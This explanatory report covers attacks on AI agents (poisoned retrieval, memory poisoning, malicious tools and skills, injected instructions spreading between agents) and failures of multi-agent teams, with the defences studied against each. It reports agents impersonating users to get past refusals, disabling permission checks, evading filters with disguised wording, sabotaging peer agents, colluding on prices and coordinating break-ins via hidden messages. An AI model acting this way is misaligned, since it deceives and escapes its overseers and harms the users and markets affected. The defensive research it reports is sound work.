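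Korn planted two kinds of passage. The plain kind stated a wrong answer. The persuasive kind opened with the question, so the software would find it, and warned that many outdated sources still gave the old answer.

| System | Correct with nothing planted | Plain passage succeeded | Persuasive passage succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| One search, then an answer | 92.0% | 32.8% | 83.0% |
| Agent that can search repeatedly | 92.4% | 11.4% | 45.9% |
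| Ten models that each read one passage and debate | 56.6% | 34.2% | 51.9% |
| Model that writes code to compare about 2,600 passages | 91.5% | 18.7% | 27.0% |

In the simplest system, the software found the plain passage for 61.5% of questions, and the model adopted its answer in 52.1% of those cases. Multiplying these rates gives 32.0%, close to the 32.8% in the table. The software found the persuasive passage almost every time, and the model adopted its answer 83.0% of the time.

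The agent did much better than the simplest system, probably because it could look for other sources, but a single persuasive passage still misled it on almost half the questions. It also seldom warned the user of a conflict. At most 14.9% of its replies to the persuasive passage both gave the right answer and pointed out the contradiction. The last system in the table was the most resistant, although Korn could not tell whether the system's method of comparison helped or thousands of genuine passages outweighed the false one.

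These attacks assume that the attacker can add to the collection and knows both the question and its correct answer. That is plausible for the accounts agent, since a fraudster can easily guess that it will look up where to pay a supplier. The agent may also find fewer correct records that contradict the false one, because the company may record an account number only once, whereas Wikipedia often states a fact on several pages.

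An attacker can also get planted text retrieved by editing a page that agents already read. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack called WARP that changed about 13 words on one popular page of user-written content. Research agents retrieved the altered page in 57% to 76% of runs and cited it in 38% to 51% of their reports.

### Honest errors and stale data

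Korn intended the plain passage to also represent honest mistakes, such as an outdated policy or a wrong entry. A model wrote these passages for the test, so the success rates are only a rough guide to how much damage real mistakes do. But an agent that adopts a false claim planted by a fraudster will often adopt the same claim when a colleague enters it by mistake.

A typing error or an outdated entry in the supplier file would misdirect a payment in the same way. The consequences may differ, because a mistyped number often belongs to no account and the bank returns the money, whereas a fraudster supplies a working account number.

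*In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) measured how changes to existing records, whatever the reason for them, affect a model's answers. Simple rules altered a name or number, or inserted a "not", in up to three retrieved passages. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, then answered questions from the retrieved passages. Of the questions it had previously answered correctly, it got wrong or declined to answer 0.4% with no altered passages, 35.7% with one, 54.0% with two and 72.0% with three.

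Many of these failures were refusals, which are safer than false answers. The model repeated an altered value in only 10.8% to 23.5% of its answers, depending on how many passages had changed. The test covered 37 different questions, so the percentages are imprecise.

The same model answered 83.7% of the questions correctly with no documents. When it received three true but irrelevant passages, it declined to answer every time, because its instructions limited it to the material provided. Many companies want this behavior because it stops a model from making things up, but it also keeps the model from using its own knowledge to catch a bad record. The accounts agent has even less knowledge to check a record against, because its model never learned the supplier's account number in training.

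### Slow contamination within a session

A long session gives false information more time to spread. Suppose an email mentions that the stationery supplier is "moving to a new payment platform" but contains no request. When an invoice with a new account number arrives that afternoon, the change looks like the expected next step. If the harness has summarized the earlier text by then, the summary may present the move as fact without mentioning that the only source was an email from a stranger.

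Microsoft's testers found this kind of contamination highly effective and hard to detect. Detecting it requires analyzing the whole session, which most of the systems they tested did not do.

Agents that research a subject are especially vulnerable to planted documents because what they read determines what they search for next. *FORGE* (2026) describes how one false document read early can change the research plan and bring more false documents into later searches.

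Luo and colleagues tested a subtle version in 3,520 simulated research runs. They invented five products in each of 20 categories, such as portable power stations, and wrote reviews in which one product was clearly the best. The attacker wanted the agents to recommend the third-best product and could add three web pages. With no attack, the agents recommended the best product every time.

Pages that only praised the attacker's product rarely made it the top recommendation. This happened in none of the runs with 18 genuine pages about the category and in 6% of the runs with six. Adding a command to recommend the product did no better overall, with rates of 5% and 1% respectively.

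The first page of the successful attack was a sensible buying guide with no praise or commands. It agreed with the genuine reviews but mentioned an extra measure of quality, invented by the attacker. The other two pages discussed this measure and reported that the attacker's product scored highest on it. In most runs, the agents then searched for the measure themselves. They recommended the attacker's product in 16% of runs when there were 18 genuine pages and in 28% when there were six.

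The products were fictional, so the models could not rely on information from their training, and the researchers had turned off the models' extended reasoning. When there were six genuine pages, the attack succeeded in 47.5% of runs with Qwen3.8-Flash but only 7.5% with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. DeepSeek mentioned the invented measure in every report, but the measure rarely determined its ranking.

### Agent memory

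Contamination usually ends with the session unless the agent saves it. An agent with memory might record that "the stationery supplier now uses account 4471" and reread the note every month, long after the email that prompted it has left the context window.

To poison an agent's memory, an outsider may need only a document that the user asks the agent to read, although Kim and colleagues class memory poisoning, like model poisoning, as an attack from inside the agent. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (*Hidden in Memory*, 2026) added one passage to each of 700 ordinary documents, such as news articles and legal filings. The passage was meant to make an assistant save a false memory about its user, for example that the user always wants exported files sent to a certain address. The attacker could not see the assistant's memory and took no part in later conversations.

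Such an attack succeeds only if the assistant saves the memory, retrieves it later and acts on it. The researchers tested each stage separately on six models from 2026. For memories meant to change how an agent acts, results varied most at the saving stage. When a separate program decided what to remember, it saved the false memory in 5.5% of cases with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 82.5% with DeepSeek V4-Pro. All six models did worse when they managed their own memory.

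The system's retrieval of the false memory depended mainly on the later task, occurring for 94% to 98% of related tasks but only 13% to 18% of unrelated ones. When the memory was retrieved for a related task, the agent acted on it 60% to 89% of the time. Pulipaka and colleagues found that the whole attack had a success rate of 3% to 66% for related tasks and no more than 5% for unrelated ones. The higher figures may overstate the danger from a casual attacker, because the researchers refined the planted wording through many automated attempts.

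A single success can do damage again and again. Suppose an email has a 10% chance of planting a false account number in the accounts agent's memory, and the agent then uses that number for 60% of its payments to the supplier. Over 12 monthly payments, the expected number that go astray is

0.1 × 12 × 0.6 = 0.72.

An injection with the same 10% chance of redirecting one payment would misdirect only 0.1 payments on average. In practice, the supplier would probably complain after a missed payment or two, which would reduce the loss. A false memory that only makes the agent favour one supplier over another might never prompt a complaint.

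People who share an agent may be able to poison its memory just by using it. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) describes an earlier attack that used only ordinary questions to the agent. The attack planted its records more than 95% of the time and achieved its aim more than 70% of the time on most datasets, though largely in idealised conditions.

Companies are already trying to plant memories for advertising. In February, Microsoft (2026) warned about "Summarize with AI" buttons on websites. Clicking one opens the user's assistant with a request already filled in, which asks for a summary and tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Because the request arrives as the user's own message, training a model to rank users above outsiders offers little protection. Over 60 days of examining links in emails, Microsoft found 50 such requests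 from 31 companies, all legitimate businesses, including one that sold security products.

Microsoft said the effect of these attempts varied between assistants and over time. But anyone could get free tools for making the buttons, so the technique could spread easily.

Microsoft's testers also often combined memory poisoning with prompt injection. One successful injection was enough to plant a record that continued to affect the agent in later sessions. The company reports "high frequency" but gives no counts.

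### Tool descriptions and skills

A model decides when and how to call a tool by reading the tool's description. *MCPTox* (2025) describes how someone who runs an MCP server can hide instructions in that description. For instance, a currency converter's description might state that payment tools work only after the agent has sent the supplier file to the converter.

A tool's description can also be false. In experiments reported in *MCPXKIT* (2025), a malicious tool's description said that the usual method was out of date and that agents should use the new tool instead. Over ten runs of each case, agents switched to the malicious tool more than 80% of the time. This attack needs only one planted description, but the user must already have connected the malicious tool.

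Skills are add-ons that give an agent written instructions, and often code, for a new task. They are central to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's computer, keeps its memory in text files and by default starts working every 30 minutes without being prompted. Users can download skills that strangers have published in ClawHub, a public registry.

Ge (2026), in *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems*, examined OpenClaw's code as of March. Each skill declared which permissions it needed, but no software checked that it kept to them. OpenClaw could isolate skills from the rest of the computer, but did not do so by default. A compromised agent could also delete entries from its own log, making an attack harder to investigate.

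Some of the 336 malicious plugins in OpenClaw's marketplace posed as trading bots while stealing login details, according to Microsoft. A plugin that steals through its own code only has to fool the person who installs it, not the model. The number of plugins shows that criminals saw an opportunity, but not how many users they harmed. Similarly, the 99 flaws catalogued in MCP software in 2025 are weaknesses that someone found, not attacks.

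### Checking against a second source

If someone has changed a supplier's bank details, a phone call to the supplier will usually reveal it. The caller should use a number the company held before the change, because one from the invoice might reach the fraudster. This check works equally well against fraud, typing errors and outdated records.

Checking a second source works less well when that source is another web page. Luo and colleagues told their agents to compare sources and distrust claims found in only a few of them. For the two models tested most fully, this reduced the success rate of the attack using an invented measure from 20.0% to 8.8% of runs. But with no attack, the agents recommended the best product only 86.2% of the time, down from 100%, mostly because they declined to choose. An attacker can also plant several pages that support one another. In an earlier test that Luo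 and colleagues cite, this made agents worse at recognising suspicious evidence.

An agent's declining to decide is a problem for someone who wants a recommendation, but much less of one for a company changing a supplier's account number. Suppliers rarely change banks, and paying a few days late usually costs less than paying a stranger. The company can therefore require an outside check for every change to the file without slowing down ordinary payments.

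### Records of origin

A record of origin for the supplier file would list who changed each account number, when, and on what evidence. If the June payment went to the wrong account, the company could find the change made in March, restore the old number and look for other changes by the same person.

An agent can know where a claim came from and still be misled by it. Luo and colleagues used software to mark any page an agent had found by searching for an idea that only one site had mentioned, and they told the agents not to base a conclusion on marked pages alone. The attack's success rate fell from 20.0% to 15.0%, and the agents still chose the best product every time when there was no attack. When the attacker mentioned the invented measure on two sites, the rate fell only from 18.8% to 17.5%. A filter for planted commands made no difference to the original attack, because the pages contained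 no commands, and it raised the cost of each run by about 69%.

### Reviewing and expiring memories

Developers can instruct an assistant not to save memories from outside documents. Pulipaka and colleagues used an automated search to find effective wording for this instruction, then let the attacker adapt to it. For false memories about a user's preferences and beliefs, the instruction cut GPT-5.5's saving rate from 99.8% to 1.2%, but the adapted attack raised it to 15.2%. Kimi-K2.6's rate fell from 95.0% to 6.2%, then rose to 64.6% under the adapted attack. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro saved none of the false memories in either case.

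Microsoft advises users to look through their assistant's saved memories, delete any they do not recognise and clear the memory from time to time. Checking entries by eye works best for obvious ones, such as an unfamiliar company's name, but a manager reading "the stationery supplier uses account 4471" would have to look up the number to know whether it was right.

Making memory entries expire limits the damage from false ones that nobody notices. If the accounts agent's notes lasted 30 days, a false account number could misdirect one or two monthly payments instead of twelve. But the agent would also forget useful facts and have to relearn them. A simpler option for bank details is to keep them out of the agent's memory and have the agent look them up in a file it cannot edit.

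### Signed and fixed tools

Microsoft recommends treating tool descriptions like code. A company should keep a list of its agents' tools, scan the descriptions for hidden instructions and check each publisher's digital signature before installation. It should also lock each tool to the approved version, so that a new description cannot take effect without review.

A signature shows who published a tool and that nobody has altered it since, but the publisher may be dishonest. Fixing the tool's version doesn't fully protect the agent either, because many tools send requests to a remote server that the publisher can change at any time. Truong-Le and colleagues describe tools that are harmless during inspection and become malicious afterwards.

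A second model can check each call that a tool prompts the agent to make. In a test by Ge with 1,081 sample calls, such models blocked 93.0% to 98.5% of the bad calls caused by prompt injection or poisoned documents, but most blocked only 75% to 94% of those caused by malicious skills. The attackers did not adapt to the checks. If one call in 100 were malicious, only 22.7% of the alarms from the best locally run model would be correct, and the rest would be false alarms.

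### Repairing the damage

Truong-Le and colleagues found that 31 of 34 published attacks on memory and document collections take effect only when the agent later retrieves the planted record. A test that ends with the session in which the record was planted would miss these attacks, and a company that investigates only the day money disappeared might miss them too.

Research on defences has concentrated on keeping false records out. Of the 452 safeguards in the review, 14 repair a system after an attack and two help an organisation recover from one. Repair takes more than deleting the false record, because the accounts agent may have copied the number into its notes, passed it to the agent that checks invoices and used it in payments that nobody has questioned yet.

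## Why do teams of agents built for one task fail?

A supplier's invoice for £2,400 arrives with a new account number. The accounts agent asks a second agent to check the invoice. The second agent compares the price with past orders, finds that it matches, and replies "approved". The accounts agent assumes that the second agent has also checked the account number, and sends the money to a fraudster.

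Both agents belong to the same company and share a goal. The payment went wrong because "approved" meant different things to the sender and the receiver. A shared goal does not prevent this kind of error, though agents with different owners or conflicting aims can also fail in other ways.

### Common arrangements

Most teams take one of three forms. In the first, an orchestrator hands parts of the task to subagents and combines their results. In the second, a chain, each agent passes its work to the next. For example, one agent might read an invoice, another check it and a third pay it. In the third, a team of equals, several agents work on the same question and then debate or vote.

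Teams also differ in what each member can read. Anthropic tested two designs with Claude Opus 5. In one, five or ten agents all saw the full task and could message one another, and one of them acted as lead. In the other, a lead agent created subagents that saw only the lead's instructions. If the manager asked the second team to pay only undisputed invoices and the lead left out the word "undisputed", the subagents would not know about the limit.

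### Fourteen ways to fail

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known catalogue of these failures. The researchers collected more than 1,600 runs from seven frameworks, which are software packages for building teams of agents, and sorted the failures into 14 modes.

| Group | Failure modes |
|---|---|
| System design | Disobeying the task; disobeying an assigned role; repeating steps; losing earlier conversation; not knowing when to stop |
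| Misalignment between agents | Restarting the conversation; not asking for clarification; drifting from the task; withholding information; ignoring another agent's input; acting against one's own stated reasoning |
| Checking the result | Stopping too early; checking incompletely or not at all; checking incorrectly |

The £2,400 payment fits at least two of these modes. The accounts agent did not ask what "approved" covered, and nobody finished checking the invoice.

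Three human annotators applied the categories consistently, with an agreement score of 0.88 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but they were scored on only 15 runs. A language model labelled the full collection of 1,642 runs, according to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026). That automatic labeller had scored lower, at 0.77. In *MAESTRO* (2026), language models that judged the same failed runs sometimes disagreed about the exact cause. The three broad groups are therefore more reliable than the exact frequency of any one mode.

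In an April 2025 version of the study, based on just over 200 runs, Cemri and colleagues found that repeated steps made up 17.1% of the recorded failures. Next came actions that did not match the agent's reasoning (14.0%), failure to ask for clarification (11.7%) and disobeying the task (11.0%). These are shares of all failures, so they don't measure how likely a run is to fail. The teams failed on between 41% and 86.7% of their tasks, but they used models from 2024, GPT-4o and Claude 3.

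The catalogue also reflects the kind of team the researchers studied. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that the agents in these teams shared an orchestrator and a workspace, and that failures such as losing the shared conversation do not arise when each agent keeps its own context.

### Newer models

Cemri and colleagues argued that better models alone would not stop teams of agents from failing, because an organisation of capable people can still fail if it is badly structured. Results from 2026 support part of that argument, although teams of newer models can do very well.

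Anthropic reports that a team of ten Opus 5 agents answered 93.6% of questions correctly on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, 3.1 percentage points more than the best single agent. The team was also 5.9 times as fast as a single agent with a large budget, though at a higher cost. Five agents rebuilding a computer program from its documentation and a working copy reached the same intermediate score as one agent in less than half the time. Anthropic found a similar twofold gain in speed with Claude Fable 5.1.

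These tasks suit teams because several agents can search or write code at once, and one agent's mistake does little harm. A payment is harder to divide, and a single mistake can lose the money. How the agents are arranged also matters. In Korn's test, the ten debating models answered far fewer questions correctly than a single model did, even with nothing planted.

The most frequent failures do not necessarily ruin a task. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the 14 modes to newer models carrying out investigations. With Gemini 3 Flash, repeated steps appeared in 71% of failed runs but also in 59% of successful ones, so some repetition may be a normal part of searching. Incorrect checking distinguished failed runs from successful ones much better than repeated steps did.

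| Model | Failed runs with incorrect checking | Successful runs with incorrect checking |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 66% | 14% |
| Kimi K2 | 83% | 43% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94% | 50% |

This gap is partly due to the definition, because an agent that declares a wrong answer correct has both failed and checked incorrectly. Even so, checking is a sensible place to start improving a team, especially since *MAESTRO* found that failed runs often finish without any error message, so they would look like completed jobs to the manager.

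Some handoffs fail for reasons that have little to do with a model's judgement. In *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026) examined 385 faults from 40 open-source agent projects. Mismatched data formats caused 28.0% of them, and changes in software that the projects depended on caused 21.9%. In a format mismatch, one agent might write £3,200 as "3.200", and the payment software might read it as £3.20. The projects included single agents as well as teams, but a team has more places where formats can clash. Ordinary software can check the format at each handoff more reliably than another model can, and with less computation.

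### Twenty handoffs

Small error rates add up when a job passes through many hands. If each handoff is correct with probability *r*, and errors are independent, the chance that all *n* handoffs are correct is

*r*^*n*.

If a job has 20 handoffs and each is 98% reliable, the chance that all of them succeed is 0.98^20, or 67%. About one job in three therefore contains at least one error, even though each handoff looks dependable by itself.

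Now suppose that a check after each handoff catches a share *d* of the errors, and that someone corrects each error it catches. The chance that no error gets through becomes

(1 − (1 − *r*)(1 − *d*))^*n*.

A check that catches four errors in five reduces the error rate per handoff from 2% to 0.4%. The chance that a job with 20 handoffs has no errors then rises to 0.996^20, or 92%. If the check catches only one error in five, the chance is 72%, and the check may not be worth running.

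Real teams may do better than the formula suggests, because later agents sometimes notice earlier mistakes, or worse, because later agents may build on those mistakes. For example, if one agent receives a wrong account number, by the tenth handoff that number may appear in a payment plan, a summary and a message to the manager. A checker who only compares these documents with one another will miss the error, because they all agree.

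The checks therefore need to use the original request and records. *The Ineliminable Anchor* links the three groups of failures to three places for human judgement: the instructions each agent receives, the handoffs between agents, and the test of whether the whole job is finished. In the accounts department, the second agent could return separate answers for the price and the bank details instead of the single word "approved". The payment software could then block the payment until it had both answers.

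### Why agreement between copies is weak confirmation

Companies often build a team of agents from copies of one model. If three copies approve an invoice, a manager may feel three times as safe, but the copies tend to make the same mistakes because they learned from the same data.

Suppose that each checker gives the wrong verdict on 10% of invoices. If their errors were independent, a majority of three would be wrong only 2.8% of the time:

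3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028.

But suppose that every copy misjudges the same 5% of invoices, perhaps because they all classify a polite note about a change of bank as routine, and that their other errors are independent. Each checker is still wrong 10% of the time, but the majority is now wrong on about 5.8% of invoices, and adding more copies cannot bring that below 5%.

*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) proposes to make teams reliable by having several agents do each step and accepting the consensus. This would help most with errors that vary from run to run, such as a misread digit, and little with errors that come from the model's training.

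Discussion can also make agents less independent. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes three cases in which teams estimated probabilities. In one, criticism from the other agents suppressed a correct minority view. In another, agents looking for consensus drifted toward the midpoint of their estimates. In the third, a chain of agents produced a confident estimate because the later ones never checked whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. A team should at least record each agent's answer before the agents see one another's.

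A second copy of a model is still useful when the first copy's error came from what it read or wrote during the task, because the copies have separate context windows even though they share their training. Mythos 5's error in the PyPI incident was of this kind.

A different model may have different blind spots, and it may avoid a bias that Anthropic measured in Claude Mythos 5.1, which graded transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude had written them. But models from different companies share weaknesses, as the reusable attacks in the March competition showed. Looking up the account number in the supplier file gives the company new evidence, which another model's opinion of the same invoice may not.

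### Unchecked claims and false authority

An orchestrator has to rely on its subagents to some extent, because repeating all their work would defeat the purpose of having them, but it can rely on them too much. Before releasing Opus 5 in July, Anthropic asked another of its models, Claude Mythos 5, to compare a draft of the safety assessment with internal records. The review found that the draft omitted Opus 5's behaviour when directing other agents. Internal reports and early measurements suggested that Opus 5 could pass subagents' claims on to users without verifying them. Anthropic called the review "broadly reasonable" and said that it planned to study settings in which a model directs other agents.

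Anthropic did not report how often this happens. As of September, it still described its main automated behaviour test as having "relatively thin coverage" of multi-agent scenarios. A user can reduce the risk by asking for the evidence behind a claim, because "the invoice matches order 1182" is easier to check than "the invoice is fine".

An orchestrator can also pass distorted information down to its subagents. In September Anthropic described a case from its internal monitoring of Claude Fable 5.1. A user had told the agent to "post" a code review. A subagent refused, and Fable 5.1 reasoned that the subagent did not accept a message from another agent as a person's consent. Fable 5.1 then started a new subagent and claimed to be the user at the start of its message. It wrote that the user had written the review personally, which was false, and did not want to confirm anything again. A safeguard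 blocked the new subagent's command before it took effect.

The agent was pursuing its user's goal, and the user probably wanted the review posted. But to get around a refusal, it invented evidence that it had permission. An accounts agent could do the same. If the second agent refused to approve new bank details without the manager's confirmation, the accounts agent could start another checker and write, "I am the manager, and I have confirmed this account."

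Such cases are rare, but a company whose agents produce millions of messages could still see some. Anthropic found Fable 5.1 working around safety filters, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised, in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored. In fewer than 0.001%, the model wrote scripts to launch other agents with their permission checks switched off. Anthropic also suspects that Fable 5.1 distorts users' intentions slightly more often than earlier models when it instructs subagents, though changes in safeguards and instructions may explain the difference.

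The new subagent could not tell who had written its instructions, because a message from the orchestrator can appear in the same place in its context window as a message from a person. The harness can solve this by storing the manager's approval in a separate record that only the manager can create. The payment software would then check for that record, regardless of what the agents told one another.

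### How an injected instruction spreads

An agent that obeys a planted instruction may also repeat it in its messages to other agents. Those agents have more reason to trust the instruction when it comes from an agent on their own team than when it comes from a stranger's email.

In *Kill-Chain Canaries*, Wang (2026) studied where this process stops by putting a unique marker in each planted instruction and tracking it. The experiment had 950 runs, including controls without an attack. In the two-agent test, the first agent read a web page containing the instruction and saved a summary to shared memory. The second agent read the summary and sent a report. The attack succeeded if the second agent sent information to the attacker's address.

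| Model used for both agents | Runs in which the attack succeeded |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8 of 8 |
| DeepSeek Chat v3 | 8 of 8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 3 of 20 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 20 |

The second agent obeyed the instruction whenever the summary included it, and the Claude models always left it out. A few further trials suggested that Claude was less resistant when it read another model's summary. That finding is tentative because there were only three trials for each combination, but it gives a company a reason to have its most resistant model read outside text first.

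None of the defences Wang added, alone or combined, stopped the attack in the two-agent test with GPT-4o-mini or DeepSeek. They checked for instructions arriving by routes other than the one the attack used. In a related test with one agent, GPT-4o-mini sent the proper report to the supervisor and the stolen information to the attacker, so anyone who checked only that the report had arrived would have missed the theft.

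The samples are small, so even 0 successes in 40 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 8%. Wang's instructions were also plain and did not adapt to the models, so a skilled attacker would probably do better.

Whether an instruction keeps spreading depends on the average number of further agents that each affected agent affects. Epidemiologists use the same number, usually written *R*, for infectious diseases. If each affected agent sends messages to *m* others, and a share *q* of those adopt the instruction and pass it on, then

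*R* = *m* × *q*.

Suppose each agent writes to five others and 15% of recipients pass the instruction on. *R* is then 0.75, and the spread dies out after reaching an average of 1 ÷ (1 − 0.75) = 4 agents, including the first. If 30% pass it on, *R* is 1.5. The instruction reaches about 21 agents after five rounds of messages and keeps spreading until few unaffected agents are left. The company could lower *R* from 1.5 to 0.6 without improving the model, by letting each agent write to only two others.

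An average *R* below one is less reassuring when all the agents run the same model. A 15% success rate could mean that every attack has a modest chance of working on each agent, or that 15% of attacks work on every agent and the rest work on none. In the second case, most attacks fail at the first agent, but a successful one has an *R* of 5 and takes over the whole team. A company would have to test the same attack on many agents to find out which case applies.

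### One agent's access to all the others

If one agent has access to the others, an attacker who compromises it can reach them without having to persuade them. On 8 October 2026 the security company Zenity published an attack on Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a cloud platform for running agents. *AgentCorruption* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that anyone who could chat with one public agent could obtain its cloud credentials with a single message. Those credentials gave access to every AgentCore agent in the same account and region, along with its source code, private conversations, memory and stored keys to other services. *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Flaw Allowed Attackers to Hijack AI Agents* (Eswar, 2026) describes the same level of access.

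Cornelißen notes that only the first step was new, since cloud security teams have known for years how attackers exploit overly broad credentials. Unit 42, a research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, separately found that a starter toolkit for the platform gave agents broad privileges across the whole account by default. The toolkit made agents quick to set up but did not follow least privilege, the practice of giving an agent only the access its current task needs.

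Amazon's cloud division, AWS, does not consider Zenity's finding a vulnerability. The first step has been harder since February. Zenity says that AWS also narrowed the default permissions sometime between June and the end of September. Companies that set up agents earlier should check which permissions those agents have.

When agents share credentials in this way, it hardly matters how well the other agents' models resist attack. A company might run a public chatbot on a cheap model and its accounts agent on the most resistant model available, and an attacker who took over the chatbot could still control the accounts agent. If each agent had its own credentials, the attacker could reach only what the chatbot could.

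## What happens when agents with different goals or owners meet?

The company lets its accounts agent negotiate with the stationery supplier's sales agent over an order of paper. The company would pay up to £2,600 and the supplier would accept as little as £2,000, so any price in between would benefit both. Each agent has instructions to get the best price it can. Each names a price and refuses to move, so the order falls through.

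Both agents followed their instructions, and both owners lost a deal they wanted. Neither agent misunderstood its task, and nobody attacked them. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts bad joint results like this into miscoordination, conflict and collusion, depending on how far the agents' goals agree and whether people want them to cooperate.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

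Miscoordination occurs when agents share a goal but choose incompatible ways of reaching it. Hammond and colleagues trained one driving model on the US practice of pulling over to the right for an ambulance, and another on an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. The two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. The accounts agent and the supplier's agent could likewise share the goal of getting an invoice paid on time, but one might read "03/04" as 3 April and the other as 4 March. Hammond and colleagues expect such failures to become rarer as models get better at communicating, except where there is no time to communicate.

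A conflict occurs when agents with different goals reach a result that could have been better for one without being worse for the other. The failed paper order is an example. A sale at £2,100 would not be a conflict, although it favours the company, because the supplier could only do better at the company's expense.

Collusion is cooperation between agents that are supposed to compete. If two suppliers' agents both quote £2,500 instead of undercutting each other, the suppliers gain and the company pays more. More capable models may make conflict and collusion worse, because they pursue their owners' interests more effectively.

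### Why the bargain fell through

Suppose each agent can either compromise or hold firm. The table shows what each side gains, with the company's gain first.

| | Supplier's agent compromises | Supplier's agent holds firm |
|---|---|---|
| **Accounts agent compromises** | £300, £300 | £100, £500 |
| **Accounts agent holds firm** | £500, £100 | £0, £0 |

If both agents compromise, they settle at £2,300. If only one holds firm, the price moves £200 in its favour. If both hold firm, there is no sale.

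An agent gains more by holding firm if the other will compromise, and more by compromising if the other won't, but neither knows what the other will do. Let *f* be the probability that the other agent holds firm. Holding firm then gains £500(1 − *f*) on average, while compromising gains £300(1 − *f*) + £100*f*. The two are equal when *f* = 2/3. If both agents hold firm two-thirds of the time, neither can do better by changing only its own behaviour, yet they lose the sale 4/9 of the time (44%). Each side gains £167 on average, compared with £300 if both always compromised.

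The company could order its agent never to pay more than £2,100, hoping the supplier will give way. If the supplier gives its own agent a similar order, the agents will never reach a deal. A rule agreed in advance, such as splitting the difference when talks stall, would help both sides if each could trust the other to follow it.

Agents that run the same model don't always cooperate. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a repeated game in which each player gains by betraying the others but everyone loses if all do it. The agents could communicate, but they all settled on the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same time.

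### Agents that stopped one another's work

The system card for Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic published in June 2026, describes a real conflict between agents. Several Mythos 5 agents were solving mathematics problems, and a fault in the harness caused some to start in the same directory. They shared files, tools and a request limit. Many shut down the others' programs and tried to protect their own. They gave programs misleading names, launched decoys and wrote scripts that kept killing duplicates.

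The agents also wrongly assumed that a safety filter was stopping them because of words in their reasoning, so they adopted what they called a "disguised vocabulary". Anthropic's monitoring found only one such case, and separate directories would have prevented it. But these agents had the same owner and no reason to be hostile, so agents that compete might clash more easily.

Anthropic then studied this kind of conflict in an experiment. Three copies of a model each had to convert the same program into a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. All the models tested quickly assumed the other agents were obstructing them on purpose. They locked one another's accounts and planted malicious code disguised as another agent's work.

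Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times per model, for up to four hours each time. Most runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, while 98% of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce, in some cases after one agent had locked the others out. The earlier case shows one limit of this result, since an agent that blames a safety filter has not detected another agent to make a truce with.

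A truce can also leave users without what they asked for. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which programming language gave the fastest code. The agent assigned to Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The losing agents then abandoned their users' instructions. That ended the fight, but in a real company each user might have wanted a say in the decision.

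### Prices above the competitive level

Two suppliers can keep prices high without ever discussing them. Suppose each earns £300 a month while both charge a high price. One could undercut the other and earn £550 in the first month, but the other would then cut its own price for good, leaving each with £100 a month. Over *n* months, keeping the price high pays better if

300*n* > 550 + 100(*n* − 1),

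which is true from the third month onwards. Each supplier only has to see the other's prices and expect a price war if it undercuts.

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested whether language models would behave this way. Two agents running on GPT-4 set prices for competing products over 300 rounds. Each saw past prices and its own sales and profits, and could leave notes for itself. Their instructions were to maximize long-run profit, with no mention of cooperation, and they could not exchange messages. In the units of this market, ordinary competition would give a price of about 1.47, and a single owner of both products would charge about 1.92.

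The agents quickly settled on prices above the competitive level, though how far above depended heavily on the wording of their instructions. Agents told that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales set lower prices than agents given the other version, but still above 1.47. The agents often mentioned avoiding a price war in their written plans, and further tests suggested that this concern helped to keep prices up. The instructions contained nothing about fixing prices for a regulator to find.

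Newer models behave similarly. In Anthropic's 2026 pricing game, three to eight agents sold goods that cost them all the same, and each had to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, the agents explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without direct communication, they used a public list of offers to match one another's prices to the penny. Anthropic does not report the number of runs or how far prices rose, so the result shows that the behaviour occurs but not how large its effect is.

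Pricing software may already have had this effect in a real market. Stephanie Assad and colleagues studied German petrol stations, where such software became widely available in 2017. In areas with two competing stations, profit margins rose when both appeared to have adopted it, but not when only one had. These programs were not language models, and the researchers had to infer from price patterns which stations used them.

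Training affects how readily agents collude. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Will Anderson, 2026) discusses Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation in which agents run competing vending-machine businesses. After Anthropic gave Claude business-specific training and trained it to resist exploitation by other agents, Claude formed cartels, lied, threatened competitors and refused refunds. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left this training out of Claude Opus 4.8. Developers can therefore reduce collusion by leaving out such training, but this may make their agents easier to cheat.

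Agents can also cooperate when their developer meant them to work separately. OpenAI's researchers reported in August that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had used file names in a compromised system as a hidden message board. Agents shared ways of breaking in, and some reasoned that they should continue because others were doing so. OpenAI cleared the board without recognizing it, and the agents eventually set it up again. OpenAI believes that training agents to work under an orchestrator made them more likely to defer to one another.

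Anderson warns that much about the incident is still uncertain. OpenAI had switched off its monitoring, and the agents probably found the board only because they were already looking for ways to cheat.

### A marketplace that favoured the first offer

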